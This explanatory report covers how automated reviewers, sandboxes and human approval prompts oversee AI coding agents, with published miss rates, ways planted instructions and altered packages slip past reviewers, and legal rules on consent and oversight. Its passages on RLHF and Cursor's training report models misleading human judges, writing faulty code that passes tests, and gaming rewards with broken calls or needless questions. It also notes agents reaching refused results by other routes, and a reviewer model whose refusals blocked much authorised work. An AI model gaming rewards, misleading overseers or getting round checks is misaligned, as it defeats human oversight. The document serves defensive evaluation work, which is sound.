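
Anthropic gives the automated reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the tools' results because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it.

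Some blocks are absolute, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside service, but the user can lift others by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's documentation, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the reviewer. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second look removes most of the false alarms. But the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, which Anthropic collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

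A low false-alarm rate can still mean that most blocks are false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, then out of 10,000 actions the reviewer would block about eight of the ten overreaching ones and about 40 harmless ones. A user reviewing the blocks would find about five false alarms for every correct block, and might get used to overriding blocks.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent tried to force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. The reviewer found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence", something that resembles consent, and didn't check whether it covered the action's consequences. A standing approval that covers only a tool's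 name has the same weakness.

Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that was worth its cost.

### When the request leaves the scope unstated

Checking what a user's consent covers is much harder if the user never said. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Each agent performed 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The tasks came from a deliberately ambiguous benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026). In one task, a user asks the agent to delete outdated experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership.

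During the tasks, the three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. This sample provided no statistically reliable evidence that they could tell the two groups apart.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. The reviewers could not have known those rules, so "misses" is a slightly harsh term for these approvals. But a reviewer that lacks the information to decide can ask the user instead of approving.

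The researchers then added the missing limits to each request. For example, one statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and a component called auth. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again, with and without these statements:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Authorised actions wrongly blocked |
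|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both misses and wrongly blocked work. Making a reviewer stricter usually reduces misses but blocks more authorised work, so the drop in both errors is strong evidence that the missing information was the main problem.

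Using stronger models as reviewers did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage requests and the product treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Showing reviewers the tool results helped only when the scope was stated. In a common test with ten model settings, reviewers given the original request missed 58% of out-of-scope actions without tool results and 62% with them. When the scope was stated, they missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them. Knowing who owns a file helps only if the reviewer also knows that ownership matters. A reviewer who knows this can still miss out-of-scope actions without the tool results, because a command to cancel a job by number doesn't identify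 the job's owner.

Codex's remaining errors point to another design fault. In one run, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. In nearly all of its stated reasons, it described the effect as small, limited or reversible. Designers should decide explicitly whether low risk can make up for missing consent. Otherwise the reviewer may classify an action as unauthorised by the user and still approve it.

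Clear limits also improved the agents' own choices. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 runs. However, the researchers took the scope statements from the answer key, so they included every limit, while real users will forget some.

Software can help users write standing rules. In *AC4A* (2026), a proposed permission system, the user describes the access in ordinary language, for instance that the agent may look at July's appointments, and a model turns this into a precise permission that the user can check and edit. The user still has to notice any mistakes, but only once, before the agent starts work.

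### Why published catch rates differ so much

Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test with paid testers, but only 46% of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded. The results are compatible because the actions were different. Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands, so the reviewer could recognise the danger from the command itself. In Yang's tasks, the command was often the kind the user had asked for, and only its target was wrong.

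Suppose that a share *w* of harmful actions are clearly dangerous and the rest break limits that nobody stated. Applying the two miss rates gives

**overall miss rate = *w* × 11% + (1 − *w*) × 54%**

The reviewer misses about 15% of harmful actions if 90% of them are clearly dangerous, and about half if only 10% are. These figures are rough because the 54% comes from just 24 actions and the tests used different versions of the product. But they show why a designer shouldn't choose a reviewer by its published catch rate without knowing what kinds of action the test included.

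Anthropic avoided an artificial mix of actions by examining real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This favours automated review, but users had chosen their own modes and may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm happens in either mode.

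### The case for fixed limits

Anthropic introduced automated review in March. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) responded by objecting to relying on AI to protect against planted instructions, because its decisions are inherently unpredictable. Willison preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. The automated reviewer's default rules also allowed the agent to install any package listed in a project's files, even without a fixed version, so the agent could install a release that an attacker had altered.

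By August, Willison accepted that automated review was better than constant prompts, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Willison doubted that any version of the reviewer could stop a malicious package that looked like an ordinary step in setting up a project's tests.

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. With automated review on, none of the planted-instruction attacks succeeded against the three Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. But the 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so even with no successes, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the results don't show how well the reviewer would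 work against an attacker who had studied it.

A fixed limit doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If the project's tests run without network access or customer data, a malicious package can't steal that data or send anything out. Willison has since worked on external sandboxes, where the agent runs outside the sandbox and only the code it executes runs inside.

The main argument against confinement is that it hinders useful work. Every new capability needs configuring, and many tasks need network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated Codex users switch the sandbox off or write very broad rules to get around it.

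OpenAI keeps the sandbox and uses a model to review requests to leave it. OpenAI says this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. In an example based on internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

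In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can still mislead it and that it doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore shouldn't contain anything the agent could seriously damage.

A sandbox can also give a reviewer better evidence. Wu and colleagues' proposed system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and shows a model which files changed and which connections the command attempted. The model can therefore tell a harmless `make clean && make` from a destructive one before it either keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

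Caper allowed harmful outcomes in 6.7% of 682 tasks, while six existing systems allowed them in 14.8–21.2%. In another test, the researchers hid the harmful behaviour inside tools and paired each dangerous tool with a harmless one that the agent called with the same command. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Reviewers that relied on the text of the command tended to block both versions or neither.

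Caper works without outside network access, so it can't try out `send_report`. An ordinary sandbox doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to reach the tool server, which then sends the report from its own machine. For this tool, confinement means restricting the call itself. If the host application blocks the destination field, the agent can't use it to choose another recipient.

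### Assigning the actions of the weekly report

If producing the weekly report never requires an action, the host application can make that action impossible. If the user can state exactly what is allowed, a rule can decide. An automated reviewer is useful for varied actions whose limits the user can describe but not list in full, especially if mistakes are reversible. The user should make the decision if a mistake would be serious and permanent and the right answer depends on something only they know.

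If the reviewer objects to an action outside the task, the host application should normally keep the action blocked and let the agent look for another way, rather than ask the user to decide. In Yan's study, people approved almost half of the overreaching actions that the model had passed to them.

| Action | Reversible? | Stakes | Can the user state the scope beforehand? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
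| Read this week's sales figures | Nothing to undo while the data stay inside | Low | Yes, one folder | Sandbox that gives access only to that folder |
| Edit the draft report | Yes, from saved versions | Low | Yes, one file | Standing rule: allow |
| Run a script to calculate totals | Yes, if the sandbox can restore files | Medium | Partly, because the script may change | Automated reviewer that sees the effects, with no network access |
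| Delete old drafts | Yes, while backups exist | Medium | Yes, by folder, owner and age | Automated reviewer that knows these limits and can check who owns each file |
| Send the report to the team | No | Medium | Recipient yes, contents only partly | Standing rule for the recipient, automated reviewer for the contents |
| Send the report to a new recipient | No | High | No, only the user knows whether the recipient is right | The user, each time |
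| Publish the report on a public website | No | High | Yes, the task never requires it | Sandbox that blocks connections to public websites |

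## Testing the approval step without making approval the target

When a design leaves serious decisions to the user, the designer needs to know whether users stop the harmful actions they see. Most products can already calculate an approval rate, the share of prompts that users answer with "yes", but this rate is almost useless for judging how well users review actions.

### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

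Suppose two people each answer 1,000 approval requests, ten of which are for harmful actions. One reads carefully and refuses nine of the harmful requests and 21 harmless ones. The other refuses 30 requests at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 9 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 21 of 990 | 29.7 of 990 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% |
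| False-refusal rate | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

If *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, then

**approval rate = 1 − [*h* × catch rate + (1 − *h*) × false-refusal rate]**

A product team knows the approval rate but none of the three quantities on the right. When *h* is 1%, a reviewer who goes from catching no harmful requests to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. A slightly different mix of harmless requests could hide that change.

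Suppose a manager asks the careful reviewer to approve 98% of requests. The reviewer can reach that rate either by approving ten of the 21 harmless requests they had refused, or by approving all nine harmful requests and one of the harmless ones.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia. He originally wrote that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she examined audits of British universities and argued that audit "has a life of its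 own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from the goal behind it. They call the simplest one regressional. If *M* is the measure and *G* the goal, then

***M* = *G* + noise**

and whoever selects for a high *M* also selects for noise. A "yes" reflects what the user wants, plus the effects of haste, mood and button placement. Suppose a host application stops asking about the tools with the highest approval rates, and noise accounts for half of the variation between tools. A tool whose approval rate is ten points above average is then probably only about five points above average in how much users really want its actions.

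*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that it is the easiest variant to correct, by discounting the measure for its noise. But the discount depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that normally distributed noise does only mild damage. If extreme gaps between measure and goal are common enough, the highest scores can go with worse outcomes. Approval prompts can have such gaps, because an attacker can disguise a very damaging request as a routine one.

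In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low in winds faster than they were built for. The habit of approving `send_report` works for 50 weekly reports to the team but fails when the fifty-first has an outside address. A test of only routine requests would miss this failure.

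In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the measure without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching more. A designer can get more approvals by enlarging the "yes" button, but this doesn't make the actions users are asked to approve any safer.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. If a company automatically permits any request type with a 95% approval rate, a tool developer can get a risky operation permitted by combining it with a popular one under the same name. Incentives can also backfire, as in the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a company rewards a team for each dangerous action refused at a prompt, the team has a reason to let agents propose more dangerous actions instead of blocking them earlier with a sandbox.

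### Products and banners tuned for agreement

Some companies present acceptance as a sign of quality. Cursor announced that its new code-suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The new model mostly left out suggestions that users would have refused, which saves their attention. But a model could produce the same two figures by offering safer, more trivial suggestions.

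Judging a design only by completed work has the same weakness, because it can favour a less safe design. In the first, fully randomised part of Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules completed 3.8 percentage points more of the necessary actions than people who decided on every action, although the true difference may be close to zero. But they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach.

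Website consent banners are an older case. A team can show different versions to different visitors and keep the one that gets the most agreement. In Böhme and Köpsell's experiment, users agreed more readily when a consent dialog looked like a software licence agreement and less readily when it presented the choice as voluntary. The experiment didn't test cookie banners, but it suggests that a team tuning a banner for agreement would have reason to choose the licence-like design and remove the reminder that visitors may refuse.

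Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 visitors agree when "Accept" and "Refuse" are equally prominent, and 8,000 of another 10,000 agree when "Refuse" is on a second screen. If the two groups want the same things, the layout produced the extra 3,000 agreements. To find out what visitors want, the team could ask a sample of them afterwards what they agreed to and whether they want to withdraw their agreement.

### Learning permissions from past approvals

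Software can also use earlier approvals to decide what to allow next. Salerno and colleagues describe one system that uses the context and people's previous choices to predict their decisions about data access. Another, called Hedwig, learns guidelines from developers' decisions and feedback and adjusts the points at which a coding agent asks for further input. Such systems could remove many pointless prompts.

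Programs that predict users' approvals are easy to overrate. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 97% of the time. Even a program that imitated users perfectly would be no safer than they are. If they refuse 14% of dangerous commands, it would also refuse 14% and approve the rest without asking. Users would then see fewer prompts and have fewer chances to correct it.

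A designer can reduce these problems by learning mainly from decisions that required some thought, such as correcting a recipient, and by continuing to ask about a random sample of requests. For refusals, Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing a "no" to one action from a "no" to a whole approach, because a user who refuses to delete a folder today may agree to delete it tomorrow, after making a backup.

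### Models trained on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve answers that merely look correct, the model may learn to produce more such answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 35 people who judged answers about long stories and ten students who judged computer programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. In one version of the story task, training the model raised the share of its wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, but barely improved correctness. In programming, overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, also with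 little gain in correctness. Judges typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on these figures. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that gave the rewards didn't see the story at all. They fixed these faults, switched to a newer language model and re-ran one of the three experiments. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

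The 2024 experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. Because of the fault in its code, the judge couldn't see the story and could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. An approval prompt that doesn't show the recipient creates much the same problem, since the user can judge only how reasonable the request sounds.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to persuade, using cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. When the models were rewarded only for successful persuasion, they found effective but dishonest shortcuts. Training could also make them worse at detecting fabricated claims. Telling them about honest strategies beforehand, or first training them on honest examples, gave only fragile protection.

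A similar problem appeared in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. Training originally discarded broken tool calls, so the model learned to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures, and it changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

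Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in real use than in a simulation, because users complain when their work doesn't get done. But complaints reveal only the faults that users notice. An agent that earned a reward for each approved action could learn to describe its requests more persuasively, and the users it persuaded would see no reason to complain. Developers should therefore keep approval clicks out of an agent's rewards, or at least count an approval as a success only after an independent check of the result.

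### A test with harmless copies of dangerous requests

To measure the catch rate, a tester has to know which requests people should refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks, proposes "habituation testing", in which the tester gives reviewers proposals that contain a serious error and blocks the actions before they take effect. Hsu and colleagues want this evidence because a bank may state that a person approves every important action when that person only clicks "yes". The agent then has more autonomy in practice than the bank's policy allows.

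For an agent's approval step, the test could work like this:

1. The tester copies a real request and changes one fact so that the user should clearly refuse it. For `send_report`, this could be an outside address that the tester controls.
2. The tester also prepares a harmless version that differs as little as possible.
3. Before each session, software picks a random position for the test request, so that some people see it early and others late.
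4. The host application shows the usual prompt but blocks the dangerous copy whatever the user answers.
5. The tester records the answer, the time it took and the user's reason for any refusal.
6. In a separate test, the tester changes a tool that already has a standing approval and records whether a prompt appears.

The dangerous copies need to be clear cases, since reviewers disagree about many ordinary ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers may agree more or less, but a tester shouldn't count a refusal as correct when sensible people could disagree about the action.

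The harmless versions show whether people are judging requests or just refusing more of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, gives the example of an overseer with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. By the sensitivity formula, that overseer scores about 2.1, and a reviewer who catches 84% of errors with 16% false alarms scores about 2.0, so the two are almost equally good at telling errors from correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer names the rule that the error broke, so the tester should ask for a reason.

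Adding reviewers can block legitimate requests without improving safety. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automated guardrails with pairs of requests for the same operation, where only the permission differs. One combination of two reviewers made no incorrect approvals and allowed 586 legitimate requests. Adding a third reviewer could not reduce incorrect approvals any further, but it lowered the number of legitimate requests allowed to 502.

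When users fail a test, it helps to know where their review broke down. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded whether programmers made an extra check, whether that check was relevant to the task and could expose the planted defect, and whether they then fixed the defect. A tester of approval prompts can likewise distinguish users who never opened the report from those who saw the outside address and thought it was fine. Fewer prompts may help the first group, while the second may need a clearer prompt.

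The tester should also track what happens after the user approves or refuses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental effort and recovery, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". If the agent responds to a refusal by emailing the same report, the user detected the harmful request but didn't prevent the harm.

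The last step in the procedure tests the software, not the user. For a test copy of `send_report` with a standing approval, the expected results would be:

| Change to the test copy | What should happen |
|---|---|
| None | No prompt |
| Destination field added | Prompt before the next call |
| Server moved to another host | Prompt before the next call |
| Instructions for the model added to the description | Automated check, then a prompt |
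| Different code behind the same definition | Probably no prompt, so other limits must contain the harm |

One trial of each change is often sufficient, because the host application follows fixed rules. But the tester can't treat the share of changes that produce a prompt as the ask rate, which also depends on how often each change leads to a harmful action.

### How many tests are enough

People are less predictable than software, so a few tests reveal little about their catch rate. If users catch 3 of 20 dangerous copies, the measured rate is 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to show the uncertainty in a proportion, is

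**(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*)**

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 of 20, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

| Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 9–23% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 11–21% |
| 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 13–17% |

Users can also get a perfect score by chance. If their true miss rate were 14%, they would still catch all 20 test requests about 5% of the time. Comparing two designs takes more tests than measuring one. A tester needs about 120 tests of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 15% to 30%.

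These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they aren't if the same people answer several. Hossain and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, because treating their 960 decisions as independent would have overstated the precision. A simpler correction divides the number of tests by

**1 + (*m* − 1)ρ**

where *m* is the number of tests per person and ρ is how strongly one person's answers resemble each other. If 20 people take ten tests each and ρ is 0.2, their 200 tests are worth only about 71 independent ones. The interval around 15% then widens to roughly 8–25%. It is better to test many people once or twice than a few people many times.

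Testing one person reliably could also take months. If a user sees 20 prompts a day and one in every 100 is a test, they see a test every five working days and need 100 working days to complete 20 tests. More frequent tests would give an answer sooner, but the user would also see dangerous requests more often. Hossain and colleagues, who used harmful requests half of the time in their study, warn that habituation may become the main risk when violations are rare. A test with many dangerous requests can therefore overestimate how well people do in ordinary use.

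### When the test becomes the target

People can also raise a published catch rate without making anything safer. Employees who fear a bad score may refuse anything unusual or tell each other what the test requests look like. A product team can add a warning that fits the known test cases, and a vendor can test with commands so obviously dangerous that nearly everyone refuses them.

Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum results before the test begins and reporting each measure separately, so that a good result on one can't hide a failure on another. They also advise testers to replace scenarios regularly, keep the correct answers secret and investigate unusually good results. It would help if the people who write the test cases didn't depend on the product's success.

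A team should also set the relative weight of the two errors before seeing the results, because choosing it afterward can make almost any design look best. Turan counted letting the agent carry out a forbidden action as 50 times worse than interrupting someone needlessly. With that weighting, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask a person about almost everything, and Turan notes that a lower ratio would have given a different answer.

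Seeded tests also deceive people, though usually only briefly. Users should know in advance that tests will happen, even if they don't know when, and they should be able to opt out unless reviewing requests is part of their job. The tester should explain each test soon after the user responds. Otherwise, a user who believes the agent tried to leak customer data may waste an afternoon investigating or stop trusting a sound product. Testers should not run tests during an emergency or in work where a moment's distraction could hurt someone.

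Employers should report results for groups and avoid using them to discipline individuals. Twenty tests are too few to reliably distinguish a person who catches 10% from one who catches 30%, so disciplining individuals on that basis would be unfair. People who expect punishment also have more reason to look for the tests than for real dangers.

Too many tests can even lead users to mistake real dangers for tests. If one prompt in 1,000 is truly harmful and ten more are tests, about 91% of the dangerous-looking requests are tests. A user who has worked this out may approve one to see what happens. The host application should therefore respond to a missed test by explaining what the user overlooked. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that such feedback may help users catch more the next time. However, later scores then no longer show how well untrained users would do.

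### Signs of a failing approval step

An approval step can stop working long before anyone notices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work. Everyday logs can provide an early warning. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long people take to answer, how often they edit or refuse a proposal, and how well they reviewed a sample of cases. None of these measures alone proves care or inattention, since someone who takes ten minutes to answer may have been reading closely or doing something else.

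| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People answer faster than they could read the prompt | Habit, or a request they already know well | Run seeded tests |
| People answer unusual requests as quickly as routine ones | The prompt doesn't make the difference visible | Put the changed fact in the heading |
| The catch rate falls later in the session | Fatigue or boredom | Remove harmless prompts |
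| The catch rate and false refusals rise together | General suspicion | Ask for reasons and make the evidence clearer |
| People refuse test requests but miss real ones | They recognise the tests | Replace the test cases |
| Standing approvals accumulate and nobody withdraws any | Approvals outlast the tasks they were for | End them with the task or after a period without use |
| A changed tool runs without a prompt | The stored rule covers only its name | Bind the approval to the tool's definition |
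| The agent achieves a refused result another way | The refusal covers only one call | Block the effect as well as the command |

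## Meeting legal duties on consent and human oversight

A user who clicks "allow" permits an agent to act, but the click may not count as legal consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as a contract, a legal duty or the consent of the people the data describe. A user of `send_report` who approves a report containing 42 customer names can't consent on the customers' behalf. The user's employer still needs a legal basis for sending the names, however clear the prompt was.

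### What makes consent valid in the EU

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", which the person gives through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree on common guidance, adds that consent should be a "reversible decision", in a passage that the law blog barnoldlaw (2020) reproduces. An approval prompt that doubles as a request for consent could fail on any of these points:

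| Condition | What it requires | How "always allow" could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person can refuse without suffering for it | An employer insists on the tool, so staff can't really refuse |
| Specific | The person agrees to each purpose separately | One click covers both sending reports and training a model on them |
| Informed | The person knows who will use the data and for what | The prompt shows only the tool's name |
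| Unambiguous | The person does something that clearly means "yes" | The software treats continued use as agreement |
| Withdrawable | Withdrawing is as easy as agreeing | Agreeing takes one click, but withdrawing means editing a settings file |

The EDPB doesn't accept scrolling or swiping as consent. Mondaq's *Undoing and redoing is still working but scrolling down and swiping through* explains that these actions are hard to distinguish from other activity and leave the user no equally easy way to withdraw. Makers of agents could also have trouble with withdrawal, the last condition in the table. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw a session's access to a folder, which would be a problem for any organisation that relied on the click granting that access as consent.

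The EDPB warns in its guidelines that too many consent requests cause "click fatigue", where people stop reading them, and it expects the organisations that ask for consent to find a remedy (Global Compliance News, *EU EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR*, 2020).

### When the processing changes after consent

The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and what the person expects. If the processing changes considerably, the original consent is no longer valid and the organisation must ask again. Using the data for a new purpose also requires new consent or another legal basis.

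This test is closer to SchemaCaps than to pinning, because a corrected spelling mistake doesn't require a new consent, while a new group of recipients probably does. But the test depends on what happens to the data, so a change behind an identical tool definition can end the consent even though every digest still matches. The EDPB also recommends refreshing consent at intervals.

### The FTC on terms that change after people agreed

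In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats some changes to terms as unfair or deceptive practices. According to its blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a company may break the law if it adopts more permissive data practices, such as sharing data with third parties or using it to train AI, and tells consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy". Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive* (2024) concludes that updating the privacy policy alone may not be enough notice.

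The FTC acted on this view about two decades earlier, when it charged Gateway Learning, the company behind the reading course Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy to share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). The company settled, so no court ruled on the argument.

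The FTC is concerned with promises a company made before it collected the data. Mondaq's *FTC warns about changing terms of service or privacy policy* summarises the position as a bar on unilaterally reneging on those promises afterwards. The FTC's description would fit well if the developer of `send_report` promised that reports would go only to the team, then began copying them to an advertising partner under revised terms. It fits much less well when the agent fills in an optional destination field wrongly, because the developer's own use of the data hasn't changed. The post is also not a binding rule, and its use of "may" means the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

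### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight separately from consent. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system (the "provider") to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the organisation using the system (the "deployer") to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

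The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. An approval step could support each of them:

| Overseers must be able to | What an approval step could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A separate record of reliability for each kind of action |
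| Remain aware of automation bias | Test requests, with feedback on what the person missed |
| Interpret the output correctly | A description of effects instead of commands |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Refusal before the action and a way to undo it afterwards |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A button that stops the whole task, including calls already waiting |

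A plain "Allow?" dialog provides only part of the fourth ability, and refusing one call doesn't stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this rule.

The Act names automation bias and describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act places too much of the burden on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider could add a notice such as "Remember that AI can be wrong" and claim to have enabled awareness, although instructions did not prevent automation bias in the experiments Parasuraman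 and Manzey reviewed.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs something like seeded tests to find out whether people press it when they should.

### When Article 14 applies and which agents it covers

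Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products regulated under other EU safety laws.

Most agents that people use directly will remain outside it even then. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category and face the high-risk duties only if they qualify as high-risk systems. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Writing code, ordering shoes and sending weekly sales figures are normally not on it. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

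People who use an agent for a "personal non-professional activity" have no duties as deployers, because the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* excludes them. The provider of a high-risk system must still design it for oversight.

Adding an approval prompt doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. If the report agent's maker also intends it to rank job applicants and email a shortlist, the agent falls into the high-risk category for employment, even if a person clicks "send". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider can't classify a system as low risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the classification, because the Commission would assess linked components with a shared high-risk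 purpose as one system. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough either, as the law firm Freshfields notes. But a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work can be exempt, and the degree of human involvement may help to prove that it qualifies.

Providers of agents that Article 14 doesn't cover must still comply with the Act's ban on certain harmful manipulation. Since August 2026, they have also had to meet transparency rules if their agents interact with people.

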